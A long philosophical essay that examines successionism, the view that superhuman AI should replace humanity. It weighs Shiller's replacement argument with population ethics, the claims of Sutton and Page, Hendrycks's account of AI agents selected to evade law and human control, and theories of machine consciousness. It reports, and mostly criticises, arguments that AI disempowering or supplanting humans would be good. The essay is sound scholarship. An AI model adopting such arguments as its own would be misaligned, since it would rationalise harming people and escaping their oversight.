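# Whether It Would Be Good for Superhuman AI to Replace Humanity, and Whether Other Outcomes Are Better

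## The question and the distinctions it needs

Successionism is the view that artificial minds should replace humanity, or at least that they may rightly do so. Its supporters include a Turing Award winner, several technology founders and at least one academic philosopher. They disagree about what would happen to humans. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organized an invitation-only symposium on the idea, called "Worthy Successor", at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

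Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that AI could remain a tool and help humans to flourish. Faggella, an organizer, told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Faggella was estimating the views of his own guests, but Samuel's account gives his estimate some support. She describes loud applause for Faggella's talk and a researcher from a major AI company who said over drinks afterwards that he did not mind if no humans survived. The researcher reasoned that AIs had learned from human text, so in a sense the human spirit would live on.

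Faggella had offered his audience a choice between preserving the species as it is, which he thought silly, and letting AI carry consciousness further than humans can. Carson proposed a third alternative, meaning an outcome other than the two that people are comparing. In his proposal, very capable AI would exist as a tool, and humans would go on deciding what to do with it. The wider debate compares replacement with a future that unenhanced humans run for themselves. Carson's proposal is close to the latter. Other alternatives are further from it, including futures in which humans and artificial minds divide resources, humans enhance themselves, or everyone puts the decision off.

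It is hard to say how many people are successionists. Samuel calls successionism "not a fringe view" and points to guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. But attendance is weak evidence of belief, since Carson attended too. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that the believers are few but very influential, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Both judgements could be true, though Lanier's is probably safer.

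### How the view developed

The idea depends on superintelligence, an artificial mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The statistician I. J. Good described one way such a mind might arise, which he called an "intelligence explosion". As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains it, a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself to be smarter, which would make it better at rewriting itself, and the cycle would carry it far past human ability.

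*Mind Children* (1988), by the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec, was an early book-length treatment of succession. Moravec expected intelligent machines to inherit the world as humanity's offspring. Yudkowsky took a similar position as a teenager, when he ranked the arrival of the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, above humanity's survival. In *Sites*, an online announcement of his essay "Staring Into The Singularity", Yudkowsky (1996) proposed reaching the Singularity as fast as possible as an interim meaning of life.

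Yudkowsky had softened his view by the time he wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, much of which he declared obsolete after July 2000. He defined failure there as an event that sterilizes the Earth and so prevents the Singularity for good. Billions of human deaths "would probably count as at least a partial failure", so they counted against the plan, but it could still have succeeded. *Creating Friendly AI*, from 2001, addressed how to build a mind that is benevolent towards humans, and in essays from 2008 he described his earlier view as a mistake. He has since become one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence at all.

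Others later took up the idea. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics*, that artificial beings who could live better lives should have the resources that humans now use. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants advanced AI as fast as possible and professes no special loyalty to biological life. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, was publicly defending succession by 2023. He said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Faggella held a first "Worthy Successor" event in San Francisco before the one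 in New York.

### Four outcomes with one name

People who talk of AI replacing humanity may have any of four outcomes in mind, and the moral differences between them are large.

The most violent is for an AI system, or people acting on its behalf, to kill every human being. When a Wall Street Journal writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to do this, he began his answer by saying that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA (reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). One can agree with him about DNA and still object to the killing, because the people who died would lose the rest of their lives, whatever the worth of their species.

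Humanity could also die out because people stop having children, while everyone now alive lives out an ordinary life. Shiller describes two ways this might happen. One generation could raise artificial minds in place of children, or the population could peter out over several generations, each much smaller than the last. He rules out deliberate suicide and force against the wishes of living people. The world at the end would look the same as it would after a massacre, with artificial minds and no humans.

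The philosophical argument for replacement concerns this childless ending. In the strict sense, replacement means any outcome in which artificial minds exist and humans no longer do, so it also includes the massacre but not extinction without a successor. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* distinguishes successionists from philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want humanity to disappear and no similar creatures to follow.

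A third possibility is that humans change until they are no longer human. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humanity could either fade out after starting digital intelligence or find a way to merge with it, and he has said that he would love to have his brain uploaded (copied into a computer). The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* argues that uploaded people would differ so much from biological ones that they would form a new species. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, by the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026), objects to the term because many technologists who reject AI successionism, wanting the beings who come next to be transformed versions of themselves, still expect biological humanity to give way.

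Torres is right that both camps foresee the end of the biological species, but the difference between them still matters to the people involved. Someone who enters the process as a human and comes out as the same person has not been replaced, so that outcome belongs with enhancement. It is closer to replacement if the process destroys the person and leaves a good copy. The outcome also depends on who gets to take part. A biologist whom Samuel met at the symposium expected only a select group to make the transition, which would leave the rest of humanity facing one of the other outcomes.

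Lastly, humans might survive without power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, control comes in degrees and at different levels. People might still choose their work and their friends while having no influence on the direction of their civilization. The definition also implies that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The paper reports three mechanisms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished in 2024: AI systems might exercise power over humans, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or simply play the main part in deciding the future.

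Much of what sounds like talk of extinction may be about this outcome. In a WIRED report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella defines a worthy successor as an intelligence that you would gladly prefer to see "determine the future path of life itself". A successor could meet that definition while every human remained alive and comfortable. Musk's posts are similarly ambiguous. In October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger program. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) recounts that many readers took Musk to be endorsing replacement, but humans could hand over to superintelligence and still be there afterwards.

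### Better, best and permissible

Someone who says that replacement "would be good" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own argument: that it would be better than the present course, that it would be the best attainable outcome, or that it would be morally permissible to bring it about.

Whether replacement is better than the present course depends on where the present course leads. The essay *why i am not a successionist* argues that building a worthy successor is worth trying if human extinction is nearly inevitable. But it rejects a successor if the alternative is a future in which human descendants spread across the planets, even if that future came more slowly and held less total value. These positions are consistent because they compare a successor with different alternatives. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports similar reasoning about the loss of power.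 An employee of a large AI company told Ruxandra Teslo that he expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not want this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

Replacement would be the best attainable outcome only if it were better than every attainable alternative, not just the present course. Suppose we could score whole futures, and the present course scored 10, replacement 60, and a world shared by humans and artificial minds 70. Replacement would be a huge improvement on the present course but still the wrong goal. Comparing replacement only with the present course would not reveal this, however accurate the scores were.

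The scores also would not settle who may act on them. A family might live better in a new house, but that gives a builder no right to pull down the old one without their consent. After hearing what Page and Sutton had said, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that they wanted to play dice with humanity's future and that he thought this should be a crime. His objection would hold even if the gamble turned out well. Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do. He leaves open whether it is a duty, and he would not bar anyone from having children. That makes his proposal much harder to carry out, since a few thousand dissenting couples could keep the species going.

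### Whose well-being counts

All of this assumes that the successors are moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, but someone who kicks a car wrongs at most its owner, because a car is not a moral patient. High intelligence is not enough to show that something is a moral patient. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody supposes that they would mind losing. If superintelligent successors had no experiences, a world with only them in it might contain nobody for whom anything went well. Shiller assumes that we will be able to make conscious artificial minds, and acknowledges that their consciousness may be the most controversial part of this assumption.

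People who agree that the successors would be moral patients still disagree about how to count their well-being. For example, suppose an island with a hundred inhabitants has enough land and energy to support a next generation of either a hundred humans, with a well-being of 5 each, or three hundred artificial minds, with a well-being of 9 each. Going without children would lower each living islander's well-being by 1.

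On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, whoever has it. The artificial minds would have 2,700 between them. After subtracting the islanders' loss of 100, that leaves 2,600, which is 2,100 more than the 500 the human children would have had. The total view gives no special weight to how the change happens. If someone killed the islanders to make room, their lost years would reduce the sum by more than 100, but a large enough gain could outweigh that loss, so a firm prohibition on killing would have to come from some other principle.

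The same figures lead to the opposite conclusion on the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist whatever we choose. Only the hundred living islanders meet that condition, and they lose 100 between them, so the artificial option is worse. If the islanders enjoyed raising artificial minds, the artificial option would be better, and on a strict reading it would be better even if the minds were miserable. Many defenders of the view therefore add an exception for miserable lives.

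Judging such choices by their effects on particular people raises a further difficulty. A country might have to choose between conserving its fuel and depleting it. The policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after two centuries nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. If the country depletes its fuel, the people alive then will have poorer lives than the other population would have had. But they would otherwise never have existed, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the policy harmed them. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this problem, known as the non-identity problem, famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

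Replacement raises the non-identity problem in an extreme form, because the choice determines even what kind of being will exist. Human children who are never conceived cannot be deprived of anything, and the artificial minds would not have been worse off if nobody had built them. Shiller prefers to say that anyone who comes to exist with a life worth living has benefited, but he adds that this is true whichever option we take, so we cannot choose between the options by appealing to the benefit to particular individuals.

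Most people still think it wrong to burn through the fuel. The strict person-affecting view cannot explain why, and many people reject it for that reason. They need not accept the total view instead. They can hold that whoever lives next should live as well as possible without holding that there should be as many of them as possible. On the island, they would still have a reason to favour the artificial minds, because those lives would go better (9 against 5), regardless of how many there were.

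## The argument that better lives should take the place of human ones

Shiller thinks that there is something selfish about fearing for our species once better minds are possible. His argument for replacement has four premises:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and the capacity for love.
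2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that make human lives go badly.
3. If we can make future generations much better off, and the cost to us is small by comparison, we should do it, whoever those generations turn out to be.
4. Effort, land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would produce more well-being in artificial lives than in human ones.

He concludes that once we can design such minds, we should bring the human race to an end and devote our resources to them.

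Shiller assumes the first premise and only sketches support for it. Engineers are copying the main functions of neurons with growing success. If neurons control everything we do, the right arrangement of artificial ones would act just as we do. He accepts that such a system might still feel nothing. But we credit animals with experiences because they behave as we do and for similar reasons, and he expects us to give weight to the same reasoning here.

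He also assumes the second premise. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, we age, want things we cannot have, act against our own interests and treat each other cruelly. Shiller sees no need to pass any of this on. He may be right that intelligent beings need not have these vices, but that would not show that designers could easily avoid them.

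The premise about resources turns a reason to create artificial minds into a reason to stop creating humans, because we could have both populations if they did not have to compete.

### From sparing the future to improving it

Shiller derives his premise about future generations from a weaker principle that he expects most readers already accept. The principle is that we should not make a choice that would benefit us a little and harm future generations far more, even if it also affects who those generations will be. He gives the example of global warming, where most of us think it wrong to keep polluting for our own gain, despite the non-identity problem.

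*Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (McMahan, 2013) describes a case of Parfit's which also suggests that it does not matter who the future people are. Someone has to cancel one of two medical programmes. If they cancel testing before conception, 1,000 disabled children will exist in place of 1,000 different children without disabilities. If they cancel testing during pregnancy, 1,000 children will have disabilities that treatment in the womb would have prevented. Only cancelling testing during pregnancy leaves any child worse off than that child would otherwise have been. Parfit nevertheless thought it made no moral difference which programme was cancelled, and many people share his intuition.

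Shiller moves from avoiding harm to conferring benefits by arguing that it is hard to draw a principled line between them. He doubts that it matters in itself whether we make future lives worse, as when we pollute, or merely allow them to be worse than they could be, as when we decline to make a sacrifice. He suspects that this difference between doing and allowing seems to matter because it tends to go along with the difference between intending a result and only foreseeing it, and his principles do not depend on what anyone intends.

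When our choice determines who will exist, a duty not to lower future well-being is also a duty to raise it, so we cannot accept the first and reject the second. Suppose that one policy leads to a population with a well-being of 60 each, and another to a different population with 90 each. Choosing the first policy does not bring anyone down from 90 to 60, because the people at 90 never exist. The duty not to lower well-being could then only mean that we must not choose the lower level when a higher one is available, which requires us to choose the higher level.

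This is a good argument, but replacement is an awkward case for it. A critic could say that we must not make the future worse than it is already set to be, but have no duty to make it better. Shiller answers that when the future depends so heavily on our choice, there may be no default future to compare against. This answer is convincing when a government has to pick one of several energy policies, but less convincing for replacement, because one of the options is to carry on having children as people always have.

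Shiller also points out that most large policies will do both good and harm in the far future. If the harms counted and the benefits did not, we could hardly adopt any policy, so the benefits must have some weight. But this shows only that benefits can make up for harms, and they could do that without giving us a reason to create benefits for their own sake.

### Artificial children

Shiller also draws on the ethics of reproduction. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed the principle of procreative beneficence, which says that parents who can choose among several possible children should choose the one likely to have the best life. He had in mind medical choices, such as using genetic tests to select an embryo. Shiller extends the principle to the choice between a human child and an artificial one. He argues that parents should choose the artificial child if it would have a much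 better life, and he thinks it morally irrelevant that such children would not "emerge directly from our genitals".

However, the principle is narrower than Shiller needs. Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, apply it to couples who have decided to have a child, and Bourne, Douglas and Savulescu (2012), in *Procreative beneficence and in vitro gametogenesis*, apply it to couples who plan to have one. It guides which child they have, but leaves them to decide whether to have children and how many. So at most it would support having artificial children in place of human ones, not having more children. A couple might also deny that an artificial mind is among the children they could have, since Savulescu and Kahane compare children by their genetic endowments. I would not put much weight on that objection, because adoptive parents are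 parents without passing on genes.

Shiller has a different reason for not relying on procreative beneficence alone. He thinks the case for replacement rests on the benefits to all later generations as well as the next one. If artificial minds could sustain a utopia, those benefits would keep adding up, and the reason to replace humanity would be much stronger.

Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, accuses Savulescu of confusing a reason to want the best for one's children with an obligation to produce the best child possible. Shiller avoids this confusion by leaving open whether replacement is a duty. He adds that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to choose what kind of children to have.

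Shiller's other limits, that nobody should use force or commit suicide and that humanity should die out over one or more generations, help to keep the harm to living people small. His premise about future generations requires this, so humanity would have to be able to die out in relative comfort. Shiller thinks it could, because the last humans would have each other and their artificial progeny for company, and so need not despair or feel lonely. That is plausible for people who wanted to raise artificial children, but less so for people who longed for human children and chose not to have them out of a sense of decency.

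### Imperfection and diversity

Shiller accepts much of the objection that our imperfections make our lives better. He agrees that overcoming obstacles improves a life, and that people who could have whatever they wanted might be happy but find their lives meaningless. But he doubts that humans happen to have just the right amount of hardship. We do not consider ourselves lucky to be prone to cancer, and we do not teach our children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If artificial minds needed obstacles, their designers could provide them. They could even create minds that gamble too much or keep failing at love, and set each lifespan at whatever length was best for the creature.

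Shiller acknowledges that overcoming limits we impose on ourselves may be worth less than overcoming those that come from outside. But this gives the objection little support, because the artificial minds would not have chosen their own weaknesses. To them, these limits would come from outside, as ours do to us. A better objection is that someone would have given them those weaknesses on purpose. An artificial gambler could blame its designer for a tendency that a human gambler inherits through nobody's fault.

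Another objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world even if other beings live better. According to an abstract by the philosopher Thomas Hurka on PhilArchive, Aquinas denied that two angels must be better than an angel and a stone just because an angel is better than a stone. Shiller agrees that something would be lost if identical artificial creatures took over the whole Earth. But humans have similar bodies, minds and goals, and he thinks designers could produce much more variety with the same resources. To those who care more about natural variety, he replies that humans have destroyed a great deal of it, and that an artificial population could live on part of the Earth and let the rest return to nature.

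He also questions whether it is fair to create beings who will be worse off in order to make the world more diverse. Yet he ends by conceding that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities for diversity's sake. These replies are in tension, since those humans would be worse off than the artificial minds around them. The tension would ease if the humans had children because they wanted them, and diversity was a side effect.

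The concession also means that Shiller's argument does not strictly require human extinction, despite the wording of his thesis. A world with a few thousand humans in it is not full replacement, but he says it is consistent with the spirit of his proposal. That is true if the point is to put nearly all resources to better use.

### Ten billion humans or fifty billion artificial minds

Suppose the same resources could support a next generation of either 10 billion humans with a well-being of 60 each or 50 billion artificial minds with a well-being of 90 each. Suppose also that 8 billion people are alive when the choice is made, and that going without human children would lower each person's well-being from 60 to 58.

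| | Human generation | Artificial generation |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Well-being of each | 60 | 90 |
| Total for the generation | 600 billion | 4,500 billion |
| Loss to people already alive | 0 | 16 billion |

On the total view, the artificial generation is worth more than seven times as much as the human one, at 4,484 billion even after we subtract the loss to the living. It is also better on the average view, which ranks outcomes by well-being per head. If we include the people already alive, the average would be 60 with a human generation and about 86 with an artificial one.

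The two views can give different results if we change the numbers. With only 5 billion artificial minds at 90 each, the total would fall to 450 billion, so the human population would be better on the total view but worse on the average view. With 50 billion artificial minds at 40 each, the reverse would be true. Shiller avoids both cases by requiring artificial lives to be significantly better than human ones and to use resources more efficiently, so he can leave open whether we should want as many good lives as possible or the best lives for whoever exists.

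The philosopher Jan Narveson would object to the appeal to averages. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), he imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of very happy Martians will join the country. The average does rise, but no Fervian is any happier. Likewise, the average here rises from 60 to about 86 even though everyone who was alive before the choice has lost 2.

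On the strict person-affecting view, only that loss counts, because the existence of both the human children and the artificial minds depends on what we choose. Replacement is therefore worse by 16 billion. *Problems of Population Theory* (McMahan, 1981) distinguishes two looser versions, both of which can count coming into existence as a benefit. On the narrow version, a choice is objectionable only if it is worse for someone who does or will exist. If we have human children instead of making artificial minds, those minds never exist, so having the children is permissible. On the broad version, a choice is worse for people if another choice would have benefited people more, including people who would exist only if we made that other choice. If artificial minds count as people, the broad version favours replacement by nearly as much as the total view does.

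On these figures, Shiller's concession would slightly reduce total well-being. A community of 100 million humans would need 1 per cent of the resources, which could otherwise support 500 million artificial minds. Those minds would have 45 billion units of well-being and the humans would have 6 billion, so the net loss would be less than 1 per cent of the artificial total. On the total view, even this small loss would be justified only if the community had some value beyond the well-being of its members.

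### Whether there is any reason to create happy lives

If a child would have a miserable life, most people think that is a strong reason not to have the child, but they do not think that a happy life is by itself a reason to have one. McMahan named this pair of claims the Asymmetry in 1981, and it is often called the procreative asymmetry. Narveson summed up the second claim in 1973, in a line that the philosopher John Broome (2005) quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this our most common intuition, and shares it.

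Narveson had defended both claims in 1967. He said that we ought to keep our promises but need not make as many as possible. Similarly, if we have a duty to make everyone as happy as we can, a childless couple does not break it, because there is no child they have failed to make happy. A couple who knowingly have a miserable child do break a duty, because they have inflicted misery on an actual person.

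If the asymmetry is right, most of the benefit in the example disappears. The artificial generation has 3,900 billion more well-being than the human one. Of this, 3,600 billion belongs to the 40 billion extra minds, whose happiness would give us no reason to create them. The other 300 billion comes from having 10 billion lives at 90 instead of 10 billion at 60.

That smaller gain is harder to dismiss. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, describes a woman with a condition that would leave any child she conceived now with almost no sense of smell. If she took medication for six weeks first, she would have a different child with a normal sense of smell. Most of us think she should wait, even though the first child would have had a life worth living and could not have had a better one. We seem to accept that if someone is going to exist anyway, it should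 be the person who would be better off. Shiller's argument for preferring the first 10 billion artificial minds to 10 billion humans requires little more than this principle.

By 1978 Narveson had come to accept a similar rule. He held that people may decide whether to have a child, but that if they can choose which child to have, they should have the happier one. McMahan objected that Narveson's theory gave him no basis for this rule, since breaking it makes nobody worse off. Narveson could drop the rule to resist Shiller, but then he would have no objection to the woman who refuses to wait.

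It is also unclear whether anyone can accept the rule and still deny that happy lives are worth creating. McMahan points out that choosing to have the better-off child produces a greater good instead of a lesser one, while having a happy child instead of none produces a good instead of nothing. It would be strange if only the first gave us a reason to act. In the example, creating an artificial mind instead of a human adds 30, while creating an extra artificial mind adds 90.

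McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, raises a different objection to the asymmetry. Every life contains some suffering. If the good things in a possible child's life had no moral weight, that suffering would be a reason against having any children. To avoid this conclusion, defenders of the asymmetry must say that the good things can offset the bad ones but give us no reason to create the life. McMahan finds this arbitrary and says he knows of no explanation for it.

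The same distinction applies to Shiller's point about policies with mixed effects. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can agree that future benefits cancel future harms and still deny that we have any reason to create happy artificial minds. So Shiller has not refuted the asymmetry, although it remains hard to defend. Frick's doctoral dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), defends it. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer thinks that every attempt to defend the asymmetry has failed, and that we have about as much reason to settle the galaxy with trillions of happy people as to prevent trillions of miserable lives.

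McMahan's position lies between these. In a 2024 article, he holds that we have a reason to create happy people, because this benefits them, but that it is the weakest of four reasons. The strongest is the reason not to harm people who exist or will exist regardless of what we do. The second strongest is the reason not to create people who will suffer, and the third is the reason to benefit people who will exist anyway.

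All the benefits of replacement are of this last kind, so it matters how much we discount them. Suppose we count only the gain of 300 billion from better lives. It would outweigh the 16 billion that living people lose as long as a unit of well-being in a created life had more than about a nineteenth of the weight of a unit that a living person loses. The argument for replacement could therefore succeed even with a steep discount. But I chose the loss of 2 per person for illustration. If each living person lost 40 by giving up human children, the total loss would be 320 billion, which is more than the gain from better lives even with no discount.

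The other half of the asymmetry makes mistakes in design more serious. If one artificial mind in ten turned out miserable, with a well-being of –90, the artificial generation would still have a total of 3,600 billion, six times the human figure, so the total view would still favour replacement. Someone who accepted the asymmetry would count 450 billion of misery against replacement and at most 300 billion in its favour. For that person, the case for replacement depends almost entirely on Shiller's assumption that we can easily leave the vices out.

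### Where a sceptic can resist

Shiller allows that readers may treat his argument as a *reductio*, showing that its assumptions must be wrong because they lead to an absurd conclusion. He finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial minds too, since wild animals lead desperate and uncertain lives. Those readers could add this conclusion to their case. He suggests three places where a sceptic might reject the argument.

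A sceptic can deny that we will ever make artificial minds, or that we could know if we had. Shiller calls both doubts very reasonable, especially the second. He cites the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who argued that nobody could ever confirm that a computer that seemed conscious really was, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. Shiller replies that this doesn't affect the moral question, and that better science might remove the doubt. Both points are fair, but until then the doubt would be a strong reason not to act, because if we replaced ourselves with machines that felt nothing, nobody would be left to discover the mistake.

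Shiller finds it hard to say what value human beings might have that artificial minds could not replace. The obvious candidate is naturalness, which artificial minds lack by definition, but he thinks it is *ad hoc* to treat that as a chief virtue. He finds attachment to our own species understandable but considers it a source of bias, like attachment to one's own race or sex. He also doubts that human beings can perfect themselves as easily as they could build better minds from scratch.

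Lastly, a sceptic can hold that we owe future generations very little. Shiller calls this an extreme view with few adherents, and he is right about its strongest form, which would permit us to ruin the climate for our grandchildren. But a sceptic needs only the weaker view that we must not leave our descendants a miserable world, that people who have children should give them good lives, and that we have no duty to stop having human children because other beings would be happier. Many people who worry about global warming believe all of this.

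## In what sense a successor could be superior

Shiller's argument depends on artificial minds having better lives than ours. Other successionists often use "superior" to mean that a successor would be more intelligent and more powerful, or that it would carry on what humans value. A successor could meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, it could solve every open problem in mathematics and feel nothing, or feel intense pleasure for a billion years without learning or making anything.

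### Capability and progress

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Moravec as saying he is less alarmed than many people because he sees his "mind children" as "ourselves in more potent form". Sutton similarly expects AI to be like our children, whom we guide and teach but who grow into their own beings.

Parents are usually glad when a child surpasses them, but comparing AIs to our children assumes that the machines would take after us. Human children have the same kind of brain as their parents and grow up among people. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations we create. Christiano finds an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing its own strange version of profit just as realistic as the optimists'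 picture, in which our automated children spread through the universe and make their own strange art.

Sutton does not rely on the comparison alone. He gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2023, and Turing Post quotes him as saying that succession "need not be viewed as bad in any way". In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that it is inevitable:

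1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks, since the cleverest humans seldom hold the most power. It is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as wide as that between humans and other apes. Patel accepted all four steps, but they are only a prediction. Sutton agreed that succession could go well or badly.

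Sutton has other reasons for welcoming succession by AI. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would be a great success in that effort. It would also begin a new stage in the history of the universe. Animals and plants are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds would understand intelligence well enough to change it, and they would design others. He thinks we can choose to regard them as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

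Patel replied that kinship would not settle the matter. The Nazis were human, but we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. When Sutton said he was open to change because he thought the world was in a pretty bad state, Patel pointed out that a Russian tired of the tsar in 1900 would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer. Sutton conceded that change should be voluntary. This concession is important but hard to reconcile with the claim that succession will happen whatever anyone does.

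Larry Page also expected competition to produce a good result. According to a New York Times account of his argument with Musk, Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote the account in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*.

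The "best" successor could simply be the one best at winning. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) explains why the winners might be unpleasant. Natural selection occurs in any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI agents could easily form such a population, because companies will adapt them to different tasks, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when doing so is profitable and unlikely to be detected. Its company will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. AI generations might pass in minutes, so selection could change the population very quickly.

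Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. His argument also casts doubt on Sutton's hope that design will take over from replication, since competing designers are still subject to selection. Page could reply that natural selection also produced human kindness and our sense of fairness. But Hendrycks expects the mechanisms that made humans altruistic, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, to work less well between AIs and us. Even if he is right, a selfish agent can still enjoy its life. His argument shows that competition does not reliably select for goodness, but it does not show that the winners would be miserable or worthless.

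Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism and writes as Beff Jezos, claims that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. He concludes that effective accelerationists should speed up this process. Even if the physics is right, it bears on which futures are likely, not on which are good. A forest fire also releases energy and increases entropy, and nobody thinks we should help it spread for that reason.

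Faggella wants a successor as far above humans as humans are above rodents. According to WIRED's report on his San Francisco event, it must also be conscious and capable of "autopoiesis", by which he means evolving and generating new experiences. He thinks that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered, and that our descendants may be too limited to find it. Consciousness and autopoiesis are a better standard than intelligence or power, but a mind that kept discovering new kinds of agony would meet both conditions, because neither requires the new experiences to be good.

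Soares makes a similar point about complexity with a parable in which an AI kills everyone and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets speak the same words, so the shows are extremely complex, but neither the puppets nor the AI feels anything and there is no audience. If capability, novelty or complexity were good in themselves, this universe would have a great deal of value, but most people would say it has none.

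Page's charge of speciesism is separate from the argument that the best should win. Speciesism means favouring someone merely because of their species. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are and have hopes and dreams of their own. He thinks even Page would want humans to defeat them. Similarly, it would not have been racist for Native Americans to oppose being wiped out by English colonists. People who defend themselves are relying on their rights to life, liberty and property, not on the superiority of their kind. The charge is fairer against someone who would reject any artificial successor, however good its life and however willingly humans had made way for it.

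### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but most of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is about why it might spread whether or not it is true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could end in disaster. They also want to think of themselves as good, and are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete. Technology has mostly made life better for several centuries, so it is uncomfortable to believe that AI might not. An ideology that casts its followers as heroes, puts them on the right side of history and promises a good future would relieve all of this discomfort.

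If AI researchers have a strong motive to believe in successionism whether or not it is true, as Kulveit's account suggests, then the number who believe it is weaker evidence for it. His account doesn't refute successionism, though, since people can believe something because it comforts them and still be right. One commenter fairly complained that Kulveit was psychologizing his opponents before he had answered their arguments, and that someone could write much the same article about people who worry about AI safety.

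He also makes an objection that does bear on whether the view is true. Successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then write as if they had shown that the likely kinds are good. Someone could grant everything Moravec and Sutton hope for from machine descendants and still think the systems companies are now racing to build would be terrible successors.

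### Conscious well-being

Whether an AI could have an inner life at all depends on what consciousness is, and researchers do not agree about that.

Global workspace theory is one of the more promising accounts for anyone who hopes for conscious machines, because its description of consciousness does not require neurons. In this theory, the brain runs many specialized processes at once, most of them unconscious. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the other processes. For example, when you hear your name across a noisy room, you can remember it, talk about it and turn towards the speaker, because the information has become available to memory, speech and movement together.

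Barnett thinks most theories of consciousness describe ways of processing information that future AIs will probably share with animals, so he expects very sophisticated AIs to be conscious whether or not they want what humans want. He adds that consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose independently in such different animals, it is unlikely to be a rare accident.

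This is good evidence that consciousness does not require a brain built like ours. It is weaker evidence about computers, because octopuses and humans both have neurons and bodies that they must keep alive, and consciousness might depend on one of these. Alexander worries that consciousness might accompany only a few of the many useful ways of processing information. In humans it seems to be closely linked to brain waves, and he points out that existing AIs have nothing resembling them. But brain waves might be a side effect of how nervous systems work, with no importance for consciousness in general.

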